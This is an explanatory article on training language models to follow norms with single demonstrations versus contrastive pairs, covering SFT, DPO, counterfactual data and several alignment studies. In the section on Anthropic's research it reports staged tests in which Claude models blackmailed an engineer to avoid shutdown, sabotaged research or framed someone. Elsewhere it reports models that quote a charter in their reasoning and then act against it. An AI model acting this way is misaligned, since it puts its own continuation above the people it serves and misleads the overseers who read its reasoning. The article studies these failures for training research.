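# Teaching Behavioral Norms to AI Models with Contrastive Pairs or Single Demonstrations

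## Demonstrations, matched pairs and how models are trained on them

A norm is a rule about which actions are acceptable in which situations. AI language models first learn to predict text from a very large collection, and developers then teach them norms, largely by example. Developers can show the model only good behavior and train it to imitate that, or they can show it matched examples in which one side is acceptable and the other is not. Many training runs do both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models on human-written responses to about 13,000 prompts, then trained them further using human rankings of model outputs on about 33,000 prompts. Success with a combination of methods does not show which one teaches a norm better. The comparison is also difficult because "matched examples"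 can mean two different things.

### One norm in three forms

Take an assistant that answers messages for an electricity company and holds a customer's record, including a home address. The norm is to share the record with that customer and with nobody else. A message arrives asking for the address on the account. Above it the company's software has added a note stating whether the sender is the verified customer or a stranger. A developer could turn this into training material in three ways:

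- A demonstration is one situation with one acceptable response, given to the model to imitate. The customer asks for the address, and the assistant gives it.
- An action pair is one situation with two responses, one acceptable and one not. The stranger asks for the address; in the acceptable response the assistant declines and offers to pass on a message, and in the unacceptable one it gives the address.
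- A situation pair is two nearly identical situations in which the acceptable action differs. The message is the same word for word, and only the note about the sender changes. The assistant gives the customer the address and declines to give it to the stranger.

A learner could draw several rules from each of these, and the useful thing to ask is which rules survive.

| Rule the model might pick up | Demonstration | Action pair | Situation pair |
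|---|---|---|---|
| Share the record with anyone who asks | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| Never share the record | ruled out | fits | ruled out |
| Share the record only with the customer | fits | fits | fits |

The demonstration is consistent with the most dangerous rule. A demonstration of the assistant declining the stranger would exclude that rule but would be consistent with "never share", which would make the assistant safe but useless. The action pair is also consistent with "never share", since it too concerns only the stranger, but it adds an explicit example of the wrong response.

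An action pair varies the response while the circumstances stay fixed, so whatever makes one side acceptable must lie in the response. In a situation pair, the request stays the same and one circumstance changes, so that circumstance must be what changes the right action. Neither kind of pair can replace the other. Suppose the assistant tells the stranger that it cannot give out the address but can confirm the street. The situation pair above does not show whether this counts as declining, but an action pair with this response on the unacceptable side would show that it does not. Action pairs about strangers, however many there are, would never show that the customer is entitled to the record.

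Developers can also combine them by attaching the same two responses to both situations and reversing the preference. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built more than 20,000 examples this way. They start from the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgments, which are meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They argue that most of the comparisons developers ask people to make are probably non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. In their data, every context that favors one response has a counterpart that favors the other, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance. For a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context asks for verified nutritional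 and historical facts, and the other asks for the economic effect on the food industry.

Pitis and colleagues found that existing models benefited from added context but sometimes gave it too little weight, and that training on the reversed examples helped greatly. This is encouraging for situation pairs, but only indirectly, because the contexts in their study mostly state what the user wants, whereas in the record example the model has to infer that a short note about the sender decides the case. They also generated their data with GPT-4 Turbo in a way that, by their own account, made the right choice rather easy once the context was known.

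### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of given responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which describes the situation, and $y$ is the demonstrated response. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. The loss would reach zero only if the model assigned every demonstrated response a probability of one.

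Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of $y$ lowers the total probability of all other responses. But the loss has no separate terms for those responses, so if the demonstration is a polite refusal, it does not distinguish a slightly reworded refusal from a full disclosure of the address. Whether the disclosure becomes rarer depends on how the model generalizes.

A situation pair is two matching demonstrations, so SFT can train on both without a special loss. The choice between demonstrations and pairs is therefore separate from the choice between SFT and the preference methods described next, although experiments often change both at once.

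### Training on preferences

To train on an action pair, a developer formats it as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ and $l$ stand for "win" and "lose"). Preference pairs are appealing partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to score responses. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out in terms of strengths: each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into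 the range from zero to one. In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Its loss, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

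with $\mathcal{D}$ now a set of preference pairs. If the reward model scores the refusal and the disclosure equally, the loss on that pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural). A lead of two points for the refusal brings it down to 0.13, and a lead of two points for the disclosure pushes it up to 2.13.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, includes a proof of this. Training therefore compares sharing against declining within each prompt, and never compares sharing with the customer against sharing with the stranger.

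This gives a precise sense in which action pairs about strangers cannot teach the whole norm. Imagine a reward model that ignores the sender and always scores declining $d$ points above sharing. On the stranger's pair its loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which it can push as close to zero as it likes by making $d$ large. Now add the customer's pair, with sharing as the chosen response. The total becomes

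$$\log(1+e^{-d}) + \log(1+e^{d})$$

which is smallest at $d=0$, where it equals $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. That is the loss of a coin flip on each pair. No setting of $d$ does better, so the only way down is for the scores to depend on who is asking. The same floor holds for SFT on the situation pair: a model that ignores the sender and shares with probability $p$ has a total loss of at least $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, again no less than 1.39.

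Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model on its own responses, adjusting it to produce ones that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the goal of RLHF. For any reward $r$, the language model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

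$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is that best model and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains of the reward, apart from the factor $\beta$, is a difference of two logarithms. For the model in training, call it $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Putting $\beta h_\theta$ in place of the score in the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

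$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, drawn from the set of preference pairs $\mathcal{D}$; $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$.
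- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began, usually the product of SFT.
- $h_\theta(x,y)$ measures how much more or less likely the response $y$ has become since training started; it is positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the reference model; a larger value keeps the two closer.
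- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from before.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both responses and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the disclosure, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. It would fall to the same value if the refusal became half as likely and the disclosure an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $h_\theta$.

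Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as RLHF in their tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. For teaching a norm, the main difference from SFT is that the disclosure now has its own term in the loss.

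### Features that merely go along with the right answer

A spurious correlation is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. Suppose the electricity company builds its training set from old messages, in which customers usually wrote "please" and strangers trying to get customers' addresses were usually curt. A model that shares the record with polite people would get nearly every training example right, but it would also give a customer's address to a stranger who asked politely.

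Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, suggest defining spurious features in terms of intervention. A feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. The assistant should still decline if the stranger's message is rewritten politely, but it should share if the stranger is changed to the customer. In their method, counterfactually augmented data, people edit copies of the original examples just enough to change the correct label, and these copies are added to the originals.

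Responses also have spurious features. If every refusal in the action pairs opens with an apology and no disclosure does, the reward model can fit the data by rewarding apologies. A response that apologizes for the delay and then discloses the address may then score well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the problem to the label, which records which response won but not which of its qualities made it win. The reward model has to infer those qualities from patterns across many similar pairs.

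The politeness problem can't arise within a single action pair, because both responses answer the same message, but it can arise across the whole set. If the preferred response is to share whenever the message is polite and to decline whenever it is curt, a reward model can learn to favor sharing after a "please". A situation pair with identical wording on both sides breaks this pattern, and so would including many polite strangers and rude customers.

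### Minimal pairs and near misses

The ideal in both cases is a minimal pair, two examples that differ only in the feature that changes the label. The term comes from linguistics. *Pin* and *bin* differ in one consonant and mean different things, which shows that *p* and *b* are separate phonemes in English, or units of sound that can distinguish words. In the middle of the 20th century, phonologists working on unfamiliar languages swapped one sound at a time to find out which differences mattered. These differences vary by language. Italian *pala* (shovel) and *palla* (ball) differ only in the length of the *l*, which doesn't distinguish words this way in English. Similarly, the features that matter to a norm depend on the request. The sender's identity determines whether a model should share a home address but is irrelevant to a question about opening hours. Researchers also test models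 with contrast sets, which group a test example with slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer.

Winston (1970), in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, applied much the same idea to a computer program that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it learns what an arch is from four scenes. The program turns each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting another. The teacher first shows it two upright blocks with a third lying across them, labeled an arch. The teacher then shows the same structure with the uprights pushed together, labeled "not an arch". The program compares the two networks, finds that they differ in contact between the uprights, and marks contact as forbidden. The third scene,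 also labeled "not an arch", lacks the support relations, so the program changes "supports" to "must support". The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program widens its description of the top block to "prism", the smallest class it has that contains both shapes.

Winston called the second and third scenes "near misses", meaning examples that just fail to be an arch. In *Lecture 15* of a 2010 MIT course, he said that examples always generalize and near misses always specialize. Given only arches, the program could have loosened its description but never tightened it, so it could not have ruled out touching uprights. Similarly, demonstrations of the assistant helping every sort of customer can only broaden the rule about whom to help, and narrowing it requires an example involving a stranger.

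Winston's program is only partly comparable to a language model. It changed its description after a single example, and the lecture contrasts this with neural networks that need thousands. The program could learn this way because Winston had supplied the relations it compared and ranked which differences mattered most. Even so, Minsky and Papert warn that the result depends heavily on which examples the teacher picks and in what order, and that a bad order could confuse the program irrecoverably. A language model is not given a list of relations to compare, so any difference between two texts can change its parameters, including a difference in length or tone that the writer of the pair never noticed.

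## Deciding whether single demonstrations are enough

Demonstrations alone can teach a norm if no competing rule fits them equally well. Collecting more kinds of demonstration helps with this. The electricity company could gather 500 in which the assistant gives a customer the address and 500 in which it declines to give it to a stranger, which together exclude both "share with anyone" and "never share". But suppose every customer in the collection wrote through the company's app and every stranger wrote by email. Two rules still fit:

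| Situation | Demonstrations | "Share only with the customer" | "Share only with people who use the app" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, through the app | 500 | share | share |
| Stranger, by email | 500 | decline | decline |
| Stranger, through the app | 0 | decline | share |
| Customer, by email | 0 | share | decline |

Another ten thousand demonstrations like those in the first two rows wouldn't help. Call the two rules $A$ and $B$ and the demonstrations $D$. For a learner that weighs rules by how well they predict the data, Bayes' rule gives

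$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the learner's odds of $A$ over $B$ before any demonstrations. The second compares how well the two rules predict the demonstrations. Both rules predict the same response in every demonstration, so this fraction is 1 however large $D$ is, and the odds stay the same. Adding one demonstration from the third row, in which the assistant declines to help a stranger who wrote through the app, changes the odds. If the learner assumes that people follow their own rule 99% of the time, this example multiplies the odds in favor of $A$ by 0.99/0.01, or 99.

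SFT has the same limitation, even though a language model does not store a list of rules with probabilities. A model that follows $A$ and a model that follows $B$ can have exactly the same loss on $D$, so which one training produces depends on what the model learned earlier and which feature it learns more easily.

This is an argument against collections of demonstrations in which the feature that matters never varies on its own. It doesn't count against demonstrations in general, because the example that separates the rules is itself a demonstration. A situation pair also holds everything else fixed, so it doesn't introduce another rule that fits the examples, such as "decline at night" when the only strangers who used the app happened to write late.

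### How models settle an ambiguous rule

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sets up almost exactly this situation. In its invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, and each prompt lists the crews' skills, recent work and prices. The clerk might follow a charter, which excludes crews that are unqualified or have already sailed three times that week, then favors the crew with the fewest voyages that year, with a series of tie-breakers. Price plays no part in the charter. Alternatively, the clerk might hire the cheapest crew. The researchers could set prices freely, so they could create cases where both rules pick the same crew and cases where they don't.

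They trained models by SFT on 8,192 demonstrations in which the two rules agreed, then tested the models on cases in which the rules disagreed. In other runs, they replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the rules disagreed. The table gives the percentage of test decisions that followed the charter for the control models, which had not been trained on any text about either rule before the demonstrations.

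| Model | Rules agree in all demonstrations | 2% favor the charter | 2% favor the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 22% | 65% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 43% | 85% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | 37% | 77% | 5% |

After training on more than eight thousand correct examples, none of the three models consistently followed either rule. GLM-4.5-Air, for instance, chose the charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest crew 55% of the time. Adding a few examples that separated the two rules made each model mostly follow one or the other.

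Training on ambiguous demonstrations also gave unstable results. The researchers made four controls from the 27-billion-parameter model, each trained first on a different amount of unrelated text. After the same ambiguous demonstrations, the four followed the charter between 26% and 43% of the time. When 2% of the examples favored the charter, the range narrowed to between 79% and 85%. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of the spread is due to chance, but chance has a larger effect when the demonstrations are ambiguous.

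The separating examples here were single situations with one response each, scattered among thousands of others, so the experiment does not show whether fewer than 164 would have been enough if they had been matched pairs. The remedy barely helped a model with 4 billion parameters, which went from 9% to 11% when 2% of its examples favored the charter. However, that model's separating examples came from an earlier batch that covered the charter's clauses unevenly. The same model reached 96% when every demonstration separated the rules in the charter's favor.

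The experiment also shows the effect of the first fraction in Bayes' rule. Baines and colleagues gave some models midtraining, an extra stage of training on ordinary-looking documents between pretraining and the stage where the model learns to act as an assistant. GLM-4.5-Air models trained on documents about charter-following clerks followed the charter in 90% of the test decisions, while those trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew in 92%. Both groups had trained on the same ambiguous demonstrations. But a few clear demonstrations could mostly override the documents. When 2% of the demonstrations favored the cheapest crew, the charter-trained model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, although in conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

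### When good examples spread to the wrong context

The models in the shipping example started with no particular habit, but demonstrations can also weaken a norm that a model already follows, because they don't show how far the demonstrated behavior extends. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on behavior that was acceptable in its context, then tested them in a similar context where the same behavior would be wrong.

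One training question asks whether a wildlife survey should filter background noise out of its recordings or keep it. The answer recommends keeping the full recordings because later software might recognize faint calls. The matching test question asks whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before keeping background sounds. Before training, Meta's Llama-3-8B recommended getting consent. After training, it recommended preserving the raw recordings and noted that background noise can reveal whether anyone is home.

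For each of three domains, the researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write 1,000 training questions with answers and 1,000 counterpart test questions. They removed the training answers that an AI judge considered misaligned, generally under 1%. Then they used SFT to train four open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B). Another OpenAI model scored these models' answers to the test questions for misalignment from 0 to 100, and answers scoring 70 or more counted as misaligned. The ranges below span the four models.

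| Domain | Behavior in the training examples | Test context | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | selecting farm animals by sex | decisions about people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | keeping and sharing research data | users' personal data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | describing animals leaping off cliffs, or soldiers in combat | safety questions about people | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

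The physical-safety result is weaker than the ranges suggest, because the two Llama models already gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of those questions, and fine-tuning raised that rate by only about six percentage points. In the other two domains, models that had almost always respected the norm often broke it after fine-tuning. The change was also narrow, since none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on a benchmark for general misalignment. A developer who ran only a general safety test would probably have missed the problem.

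Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. Shared vocabulary is part of the cause, but rewording the test questions only reduced the effect. The researchers also found that training questions and their counterparts had very similar internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes from a text, and that training shifted both in similar directions. Pushing the two sets of representations apart during training substantially reduced misalignment in most settings, while the models still learned most of the training material. This links the table of rules to the model's internal representations. If a model represents a wildlife survey and a smart home almost identically, and no example gives it a reason to distinguish them, what it learns about one will tend to carry over to the other.

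Because the researchers had written these datasets to produce the effect, they also tested existing data. They searched Dolly, a popular public instruction dataset, and selected 391 ordinary examples in which the model picks the best or worst of several options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tire. Training on these made models more willing to answer questions like which applicant to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, where the options were groups such as older, disabled or immigrant applicants. Training on 391 random Dolly examples had a smaller effect, so the selection still mattered.

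The attempted remedies are the most useful results for choosing between demonstrations and pairs. Generic safety data did not reliably help. On the privacy task, misalignment stayed high even with 4,000 safe question-and-answer examples mixed into the 1,000 training examples, and it did not fall steadily as the number of safe examples rose from 500. Examples from the affected context worked far better. About 50 returned the misalignment rate on privacy to its starting level, and 25 were enough for gender equality. For physical safety, the Qwen models needed 50 and the Llama models needed 10.

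Fifty examples from the right context therefore beat 4,000 from the wrong ones, as the underdetermination argument predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the added questions as counterparts to questions already in the training set, but Bakman and colleagues did not compare matched additions with unmatched ones, so the result doesn't show that situation pairs helped. Fifty privacy examples that resembled nothing in the training set might have worked just as well. The added examples also came from the same pool as the test questions, which probably made the task easier.

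Two remedies required no retraining. Telling the model that appropriate behavior depends on context reduced misalignment on privacy by up to six percentage points but sometimes increased it in the other domains. Putting between 2 and 32 good examples from the affected context into the prompt nearly eliminated the problem, except for Llama-3-8B on gender equality. Using good examples, whether in training or in the prompt, requires the developer to know which context is at risk, and Bakman and colleagues consider this the main practical difficulty.

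### Giving reasons instead of contrasts

Including the reason for an action in a demonstration can separate two rules without a contrastive pair. Suppose the assistant tells the customer, "You're verified as the account holder, so here is the address." The action is the same as before, but an assistant following the app rule would have given a different reason. The two rules now predict different responses, even though the data includes no new situation.

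The best evidence for single demonstrations comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from acting unethically in staged scenarios that tempted them to do so. In a typical test, the model has a goal and access to a company's email, and discovers that it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of trials, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

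The researchers first tried plain demonstrations. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and trained on those. Misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by reward model score worked even less well, which they attribute to the reward model being poor at identifying good behavior in such settings.

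Next they changed how the assistant responded. They generated the transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still declined the unethical option, but it more often discussed its ethics and values as it did so. The best of these datasets reduced misalignment to about 3%, and the results were similar when every dataset had the same number of transcripts. Expanding the training set to about 85 million tokens (word fragments) reduced misalignment to about 1%.

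The plain transcripts may have taught so little because they fit too many rules. In many of them, the assistant ignored the temptation and did its assigned work, which fits "do the urgent task first" as well as "don't blackmail people." A response that raises the unethical option and rejects it for a stated reason fits fewer rules. It also contains some of the information in an action pair, because it describes an unacceptable action and explains why it is unacceptable. However, the model imitates the whole text and never trains against a rejected response.

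The researchers then tried training data that was very different from the tests. In their "difficult advice" data, the person faces the dilemma and the assistant advises them. For instance, the person might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around some form of oversight. Training on only 3 million tokens of this advice matched the improvement from the set 28 times larger, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Training on scenarios close to the tests had not improved held-out measures in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on the staged temptations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did.

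To produce the advice, Claude wrote a scenario and a question, improved the question, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. The constitution is the company's published description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped improving the question, misalignment was 2%, about the same as with the full procedure. Skipping the final rewrite left it at 19%, barely below Sonnet 4's starting rate.

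This last result complicates the case for including reasons. The unrewritten answers were already advice about ethical dilemmas, drafted under instructions to respect the constitution, so they presumably contained reasons too. If so, including reasons was not enough, and something about the rewritten answers made the difference. They might have had better arguments, a steadier commitment to the same principles or better judgment about what to recommend, but the study does not separate these possibilities.

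This work did not test pairs either, so we can't tell from it whether 3 million tokens of matched situations, with or without explanations, would have done better or worse than the advice. The first set of transcripts still shows that thousands of plain demonstrations of correct actions, in nearly the right situations, can leave most of a problem in place. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, concludes that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone and that combining the two appears to work best.

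### When descriptions replace demonstrations

If reasons matter so much, a developer might be able to describe a norm and skip the examples, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effect of such documents weakened as the tests became less similar to the training material, and it disappeared on tests of autonomous action.

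In the charter used by Baines and colleagues, seven clauses can decide which crew gets a voyage. In this part of the study, the demonstrations all followed the charter, but only five of those clauses ever decided a case. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. Models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without midtraining on the documents. On the two undemonstrated clauses, midtraining on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53%, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's from 26% to 37%.

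Even this modest gain depended partly on examples. About half of the documents were worked cases. In one, a company memo explains that an operator wrongly chose a crew for its low registry number, when another crew should have won on an earlier tie-breaker. The researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated clauses with the same amount of general description. They report that this reduced the gain "by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma. The phrase could mean that 73% of GLM's 34-point gain remained, leaving about 25 points, or that 73% of it disappeared, leaving about 9.

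A separate experiment with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma is easier to interpret. The researchers removed the worked cases for every clause, leaving only descriptions, and then trained the model on the ambiguous demonstrations. It followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 22% without any charter documents and 65% with the full set. Descriptions alone therefore provided about a third of the full set's benefit.

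This contradicts Kutasov and colleagues less than it seems to. They got their best results by attaching reasons to examples of good responses, whereas Baines and colleagues replaced examples with descriptions. Both sets of results fit the view that explanations are useful additions to examples but poor substitutes for them. The settings also differ greatly. The charter's tie-breakers are arbitrary, so a model can't work out an undemonstrated clause from general good sense, but a model that understands why blackmail is wrong has some chance of recognizing a related wrong.

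Some of the shipping results count against relying on explanations, though. Adding a short phrase to each demonstration, such as a note that the clerk had acted under the charter, had no strong effect. The phrase was more a label than an argument, but the result suggests that naming a rule is not enough. A model can also learn to give a reason that doesn't determine what it does. When a model that had read the charter documents was trained with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task, it often considered the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

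Demonstrating some rules can even weaken a model's use of others. Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language, "Python 4", and trained models on documents describing its rules. They then trained the models on solved problems that used four of the rules but never the other four. GLM-4.5-Air applied the undemonstrated rules in 75% of the questions designed to call for them before this second stage, 68% after 256 examples, and 50% after 1,024. The smallest model tested fell from 48% to 9%. The researchers found this surprising. One possible explanation is that a thousand programs that never use a feature are also consistent with the language not having it.

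### Signs that demonstrations will do, and signs that they will not

Single demonstrations are a reasonable choice for a norm that holds everywhere. Every line in Python 4 ends with two semicolons, and 256 examples taught this almost perfectly to models that had never read about the language. The rule has no exceptions, so the examples didn't need to show any. Demonstrations are also likely to be enough when the ordinary data already include cases that distinguish between the plausible rules. In the shipping experiments, models trained without contrastive pairs followed the five demonstrated clauses at least 92% of the time when every example distinguished the charter from the price.

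Before training, a developer can list two or three other rules that a careless reader might infer from the examples, then count the examples where the intended norm and those rules would call for different responses. If the count is zero, more data from the same source won't help. When a norm has several conditions, the same check applies to each one, because a condition that never changes the correct response is effectively absent from the data, however often the other parts of the norm appear.

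Single demonstrations also may not be enough when a neighboring context calls for the opposite action. For example, a company that trains its assistant to read account details to its own engineers should test, before and after training, whether the assistant will also read them to a stranger. If the rate of bad answers hasn't changed, the model was already distinguishing the two contexts and the demonstrations did no harm. If the rate has risen, a few dozen examples from the neighboring context are a better use of effort than thousands of general safety examples. These examples should not all be refusals, or the model may start refusing harmless requests too, which is known as over-refusal.

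Some signs that single demonstrations are not enough appear only after training. Results that vary widely between runs on the same demonstrations suggest that the rule the model learns depends on chance. A model may also do well on tests that resemble its training data but still misbehave in very different situations, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A model's statements about the norm are weaker evidence, since the models that hired the cheapest crew could still recite the charter.

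When demonstrations fall short, the remedy depends on whether the developer can name the feature that the examples leave ambiguous. If the feature is whether the sender is the customer, a situation pair can vary it directly. If the norm is as broad as "don't use unethical means to reach a goal", nobody can list all the situations in which it applies. For such norms, well-reasoned responses have worked better than plain demonstrations so far, but they haven't been shown to work better than contrastive pairs.

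## Writing pairs of situations in which the right action changes

Once a developer knows which feature the demonstrations leave ambiguous, the easiest way to make a situation pair is to edit an existing situation until the right action changes. Most of what researchers know about such edits comes from work on text classifiers, which are models that assign labels to texts. Pairs for classifiers have the same structure, except that the edit changes the right label, such as "favorable review", instead of the right action. A developer writing pairs for a norm can use the same method and should expect similar mistakes.

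### How people edit an example to change its label

To build their counterfactually augmented data, Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each editor received a text and a label that did not fit it, and had to revise the text so that:

- the new label applied
- the text remained coherent
- nothing changed unnecessarily

The coherence requirement prevents an editor from reversing a glowing review by just adding "I hated it" at the end. An editor also can't write a new review of a different film, because the ban on unnecessary changes keeps the two reviews similar enough to show which changes reversed the sentiment.

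For sentiment analysis, the researchers sampled 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, and sent each to two editors to revise. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and ended up with 2,440 pairs. Some editors changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, while others swapped an adjective or put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic. Editors spent about five minutes on each revision and were paid 65 cents for it.

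The researchers then trained several classifiers. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of an LSTM (an older type of neural network, trained here from scratch) and of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | LSTM, original reviews | LSTM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
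| 1,707 revisions | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

After training on originals alone, the LSTM did little better than chance on the revised reviews. Doubling the number of originals barely helped, so the gain from the pairs did not come from having more data. BERT did better than the LSTM on the revised reviews when it was also trained on originals alone.

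The same pool of editors revised the training and test reviews, so testing on the revised reviews favors models trained on pairs. Results on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts are better evidence. BERT scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher on these after training on pairs than after training on the same number of original reviews.

The other dataset covers natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Editors wrote four revisions of each original. They kept the premise fixed and revised the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then kept the hypothesis fixed and revised the premise the same way. For example, when a premise placed some students in a lecture hall, one editor changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field." Other workers checked the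 labels.

BERT correctly classified 44.6% of the examples with revised premises after training on about 8,300 originals, and 54.3% after training on the full set of about 500,000. When it was trained on 1,666 originals and their 6,664 revisions, it classified 64.6% correctly. On ordinary test examples, however, training with the revisions gave lower accuracy than training on the same number of originals (73.5% compared with 77.8%).

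### Why an edit removes a misleading feature

In the original film reviews, "romantic" tended to appear with praise and "horror" with criticism, and simple classifiers treated both words as evidence of the reviewer's opinion. Editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined data a review containing "horror" appeared once with each label, and the word no longer predicted either.

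Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, work this out for a simple linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each example has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label stays the same after training, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to the label may change:

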